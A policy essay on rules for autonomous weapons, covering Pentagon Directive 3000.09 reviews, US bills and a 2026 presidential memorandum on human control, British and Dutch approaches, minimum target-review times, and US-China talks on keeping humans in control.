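A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Whether a change requires review therefore depends largely on how broadly officials worded that approval. Moving a drone into a city clearly requires a new review if officials approved it for "armoured vehicles in open terrain", but may not if they approved it for "ground targets".

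The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, though this waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This definition is sensible because an armed force can eliminate that risk only by never firing. But the directive does not specify an acceptable level, and officials can set a different one for each weapon without telling the public.

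NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* had endorsed the earlier version, judging that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe, reliable and lawful. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's view that existing tests could not provide the necessary assurance. Perhaps it meant that the right officials were asking the right questions and only needed better evidence, but without that evidence their reviews would be as limited as the tests.

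### Spelling out human judgement

The Senate draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system must provide. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system must give them monitoring data and record its target selection data and logic.

Such a list is easier to check than a phrase, but two of its items are hard to meet with learning systems. A neural network can record the picture it received and the label it gave, but that record doesn't show the logic behind the label. An operator also can't take manual control of a drone when its link is down.

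Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate that same month, would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from attacking any target an authorised operator has not already selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version left it out.

The rule's wording may allow more than Schiff intends. It forbids attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected beforehand, which could allow an operator to select a whole class, such as tanks, before launch. Under that reading, a drone that lost its link could keep searching for tanks and attack anything it had learned to classify as one. To protect bystanders from classification errors, the rule would have to require operators to select particular targets.

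The bill would also make one commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. This would formally close the responsibility gap. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who may be a general far from the fighting. Such an officer can fairly be held accountable for deciding to use a drone model and for knowing its record, but may not be able to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over each use of force, as the bill also requires.

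### The missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

Commentators disagreed about what the update should do. Just Security called for clearer definitions. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, argued that definitions would not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the machines. CSIS called for the rules to cover targeting software too. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so officials can treat a program that recommends a thousand targets as outside its scope.

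The memorandum has no rule on continued learning, but it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a reliable system as one that performs without failure "under given conditions", and a robust system as one that maintains its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended. Robustness is a very demanding requirement for a trained model, because nobody can test every condition its makers did not intend. A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A drone with no communications link is hard to call controllable under that definition once it has launched, whatever limits its operators set beforehand.

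Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company supplying the models can disable an AI system that government forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule against modification without approval helps predictability because it gives testers a chance to examine a new version before operators use it, and operators a chance to practise. The rule against disabling a system is more mixed, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model could warn the government but could not switch the model off. Someone in government would therefore need the authority and expertise to act on the warning quickly.

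The memorandum also ordered intelligence and defence officials to produce standard TEVV methods by 3 October, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants firmer limits on military AI.

### Pressure for speed

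The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in the most advanced commercial models "without delay". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. In *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Oliverio (2026) describes it as an answer to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. An internal memo that Vincent obtained sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Officials were to consult Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of December and send President Trump a candidate for commander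 by 7 January. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to make the enemy spend more than one's own side. The mission statement does not mention testing or reliability. The 2023 directive still requires the services to test these weapons however they buy them, and that duty would apply to the command unless the awaited update removed it.

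A single command need not make matters worse, since it could keep one record of incidents for all the services, train handlers, and require suppliers to announce every update. Whether it does so will depend on what its commander is judged on, because an officer judged on the number of drones delivered by October 2027 has little reason to delay a delivery for another 3,000 trials.

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* also urges the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and tells its leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technology. The commission expected better testing to accompany faster adoption, but so far faster adoption has been easier to order than better testing.

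### Staff who can say no

The commission proposed that every national security agency and every branch of the armed forces have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time only the Department of Defense had one, and elsewhere volunteers did the work part-time. The commission also wanted ways for staff to raise concerns and for people harmed by AI decisions to appeal.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit that surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether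 anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to support a percentage, and some were at an early stage, so the staffing figures are more informative. The division that teaches the Pentagon about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Each of the three would have more than 100 projects to advise. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors that it should deal with the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

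JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. The directive covers office software as well as weapons, from planning to retirement. Such an officer is useful for learning systems because somebody has to decide whether an update is large enough to need new tests. The supplier has an interest in saying that none are needed, and the unit waiting for the update may agree.

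### Control over a system's whole life

JSP 936 followed an inquiry by a House of Lords committee, which published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee thought the government's practice fell short of its promises about responsible military AI. It asked for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, from design to use. It also asked for an official definition of such weapons, because it doubted that Britain could make meaningful policy without one.

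In its February 2024 reply, the government accepted much of the committee's general approach but declined to adopt a definition. It argued that a narrow one could soon go out of date and hinder international talks. A definition tied to current technology might indeed miss later weapons, but the committee had offered one based on what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. The Geneva group has since agreed on a definition of this general kind, which weakens the government's objection.

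The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023. The commission's non-binding 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, also recommends that states build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start instead of inspecting the finished product.

Even responsible designers cannot foresee everything that training will produce. There is therefore a stronger case for control over a system's whole life than for responsible design alone, because such control also covers the years after unexpected behaviour appears.

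### Minimum review times and certificates

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes minimum times for people to review targets. It appeared soon after the strikes on Iran, when the pace of targeting had become a public issue.

A minimum review time limits how many attacks a given number of reviewers can approve. A reviewer who must spend ten minutes on each target can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 20 reviewers can approve at most 960 a day. A commander who wants more has to find more reviewers. Without a minimum, the commander can tell the same 20 people to work faster, and the plan would not show the change.

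The rule's weakness is that a tired officer can wait out the minimum time without paying attention and then press the button. It would work better if it required reviewers to do something during that time, such as open a recent image from a second source. It would also need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, because any useful minimum would be longer than the missile's flight.

The paper also proposes certification before the government buys a system. The buyer has the most power at that point, since a company that wants a contract will disclose things it might withhold later. Updates make certification difficult, as they do legal reviews. A certificate would have to lapse with each significant update or cover only the parts that stay fixed, such as a verified monitor.

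### Research on teams and trust

Some of these rules depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Officials cannot set a sensible review time without knowing how quickly attention fades, or certify a team without a way to measure it. The commission noted that it is hard to tell people enough about a machine without overloading them. It proposed that the national security laboratories run a long-term programme on human-AI teaming, including experiments involving the people who would use the systems.

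CSET made a narrower proposal the same year, calling for more research on what creates trust in human-machine teams. Both proposals have had some success. The National Academies produced a research plan for human-AI teaming in 2022, and DARPA's air combat programme measured pilots' trust in flight. Such research costs far less than the weapons and has already overturned some reassuring assumptions, such as the belief that explanations help people catch errors.

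The commission also hoped that research would help machines interpret the context of a situation. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, doubts that research can go far enough. He criticises Schmidt and others for treating the gaps in military AI as temporary problems that more data and computing power will solve. A computer compares its input with patterns it has learned, which he does not consider judgement.

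AI has improved so much since 2021 that a permanent limit is difficult to defend. Ramos's claim is easier to defend if it is about knowing when to rely on a machine. A system that reads a street correctly 99 times out of 100 may well be better than a frightened 20-year-old soldier, but the platoon leader still needs some sign of when the system is wrong.

### Talks with rivals instead of a ban

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It judged that armed forces could use these weapons lawfully if they were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorised their use, and it expected the weapons to bring military and humanitarian benefits. It saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and said that nobody could yet verify an arms control agreement on AI. It warned allies that joining a ban could make it harder for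 their forces to fight alongside American ones.

Campaigners for a ban replied that the commission had understated the danger to civilians. They have a point, because the commission's favourable judgement applies only to weapons that are "properly designed and tested", and the commission itself explains in its chapter on testing that agencies lacked the means to establish whether a system met this condition. The events of 2026 in Zaporizhzhia also fit the campaigners' fears better than the commission's hopes. But a treaty would not have protected the three people who died there if Russia had ignored it.

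The commission recommended talks rather than a ban. It said the United States should discuss AI in its existing security dialogue with Russia, open a similar one with China, and press both to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The dialogue with Russia stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill would.

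Nobody can check a promise like this from outside. The commission argued that it could still be stabilising, and described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which countries have less reason to automate if they are confident that others are not doing so. That is actually a different game. These illustrative numbers show how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival automates |
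|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans in control** | 4 | 0 |
| **Automate** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival keeps humans in control, this country does best to do the same, because restraint is then worth 4 and automating 3. Each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other, so even an unverifiable promise can help. In a true prisoner's dilemma, automating while the rival holds back would be worth more than 4, say 5. Each side would then automate regardless of what it expected the other to do, and a promise without inspection would achieve very little.

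Nuclear launch probably resembles the game in the table, since a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake is a disaster for its owner too. Attack drones look more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that lets its drones choose targets under jamming may win battles against one that does not, while the drones' mistakes mostly harm other people. Talks alone are therefore more promising for nuclear weapons than for drones.

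The two governments may also mean different things by control. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. One is that the weapon can learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond human expectations, which no American policy singles out in this way. Another is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon must have all five features to meet the Chinese definition, so a drone that kept learning in the field would fall outside it if someone could switch it off. In 2026 Brookings published work by American and Chinese authors on human control. Such exchanges are not binding, but they can reveal differences like this before diplomats sign a text that the two sides interpret differently.

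Agreements on drones would need inspection, and the commission asked the departments of defense and energy to look for methods that would reassure other countries without revealing secrets. Inspecting drones is harder than counting missiles because a drone's owner could load a different model after inspectors had watched it wait for human approval.
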